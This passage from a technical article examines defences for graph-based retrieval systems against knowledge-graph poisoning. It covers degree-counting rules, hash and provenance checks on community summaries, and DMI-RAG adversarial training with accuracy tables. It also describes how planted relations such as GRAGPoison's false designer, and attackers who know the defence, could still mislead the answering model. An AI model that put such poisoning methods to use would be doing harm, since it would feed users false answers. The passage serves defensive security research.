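Fei and colleagues tested the rule on HippoRAG 2 and Graphiti but not on Microsoft's GraphRAG, where the ranking of relations depends on degree. A similar but untested rule for GraphRAG could count all of one writer's links to an entity as a single link. With five supporting entities, Brell would then have a degree of 1 instead of 6 and the bridge a degree of 4, so the false relation would score 5 and the true one would still score 7. However, an archive run by one organisation would also count as one writer, so forty genuine buildings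 would add no more to Reyl's degree than one.

### Integrity checks on derived structures

Park and colleagues suggest three defences against tampering with derived structures, none of which they tested. The system could record which entities and relations each derived structure came from, so that an audit could compare the two. It could also check at question time whether a summary still matches the items it describes, or build summaries and scores with methods that give little weight to outliers. They warn that all three would use up some of the computing time that derived structures are meant to save.

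The first two should detect a false sentence inserted into a community report after indexing, because nothing in the underlying data supports it. They would not detect a report that accurately summarises planted relations. The third would also help against planted text, but it would tend to leave out a correction that appears in only one source.

Park and colleagues argue that tampering is very hard to verify because a summary has no single correct version. A simpler check is for the system to store a hash of each summary when it writes it, and keep the hashes where the attacker can't reach them. This would reveal any later change without needing a correct version for comparison. The system could also recompute PageRank scores and degrees from the graph and compare them with the stored values. These are ordinary security measures, though nobody has measured their overhead on a large graph.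 They would not stop an insider who also controlled the hashes.

### Training the model on corrupted graphs

DMI-RAG trains the answering model to cope with poison that reaches it, while the other defences try to remove poison before the model reads it. Some of the same researchers presented DMI-RAG as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *DMI-RAG*, by Fei, Fei and colleagues, considers three kinds of damage to a curated graph: added triples, deleted triples and changed relations.

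Part of the training teaches the model to prefer its answer from a clean piece of the graph to its answer from a corrupted piece. Another part teaches it to treat a clean piece and a harmlessly altered copy as similar, and a corrupted copy as different. Two helper models produce the harmless and harmful versions. The harmful versions become more difficult as the main model improves.

The researchers corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the triples in a graph taken from Wikidata, split equally among the three kinds of damage. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers exactly matched the correct ones on HotpotQA. ATM, the strongest competitor, also trains a model on misleading evidence but treats the graph as plain text.

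| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | ATM | DMI-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean graph | 38.2% | 43.1% | 46.2% |
| Correct with 30% corrupted | 19.5% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 49.0% | 29.9% | 13.9% |

At 10% corruption, DMI-RAG lost 4.2% of its correct answers and ATM lost 12.3%. Removing the gradual increase in difficulty lowered DMI-RAG's score by 8.3 points, more than removing either part of the training did.

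Some of this resistance may come from the model's own knowledge. At 30% corruption, a fifth of the original triples are missing or changed. If those were spread at random, both links of a two-hop answer would survive only 64% of the time, yet the model kept 86% of its correct answers. It may have found other paths through the graph or used facts from its training about the well-known subjects in HotpotQA. Its training would not supply such facts for a private archive.

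This training should help with broken chains and triples that don't fit their surroundings. It should help less against GRAGPoison, because its single false designer fits the graph as well as the true one and comes with supporting relations. Targeted attacks also change far less of the graph, but they change the parts that matter. A model trained to discount triples that disagree with the rest of the graph might also reject a genuine correction.

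The poster also covers attackers who know how the defence works. These attackers target one part of the training, make only small changes, or attack both parts together. According to Fei and colleagues, all three attacks fail, because a corruption that gets past one part becomes easier for the other to detect. Their evidence is mainly how often the model detected the corruption, and they do not report how many questions it then answered correctly.

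Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly 620 to 830 processor-hours. Answers took 38% longer, which the poster calls negligible. Operators who use a commercial model through an API usually can't train it this way, but they can still use trust scores and limits on links, which depend only on their own index and search software.
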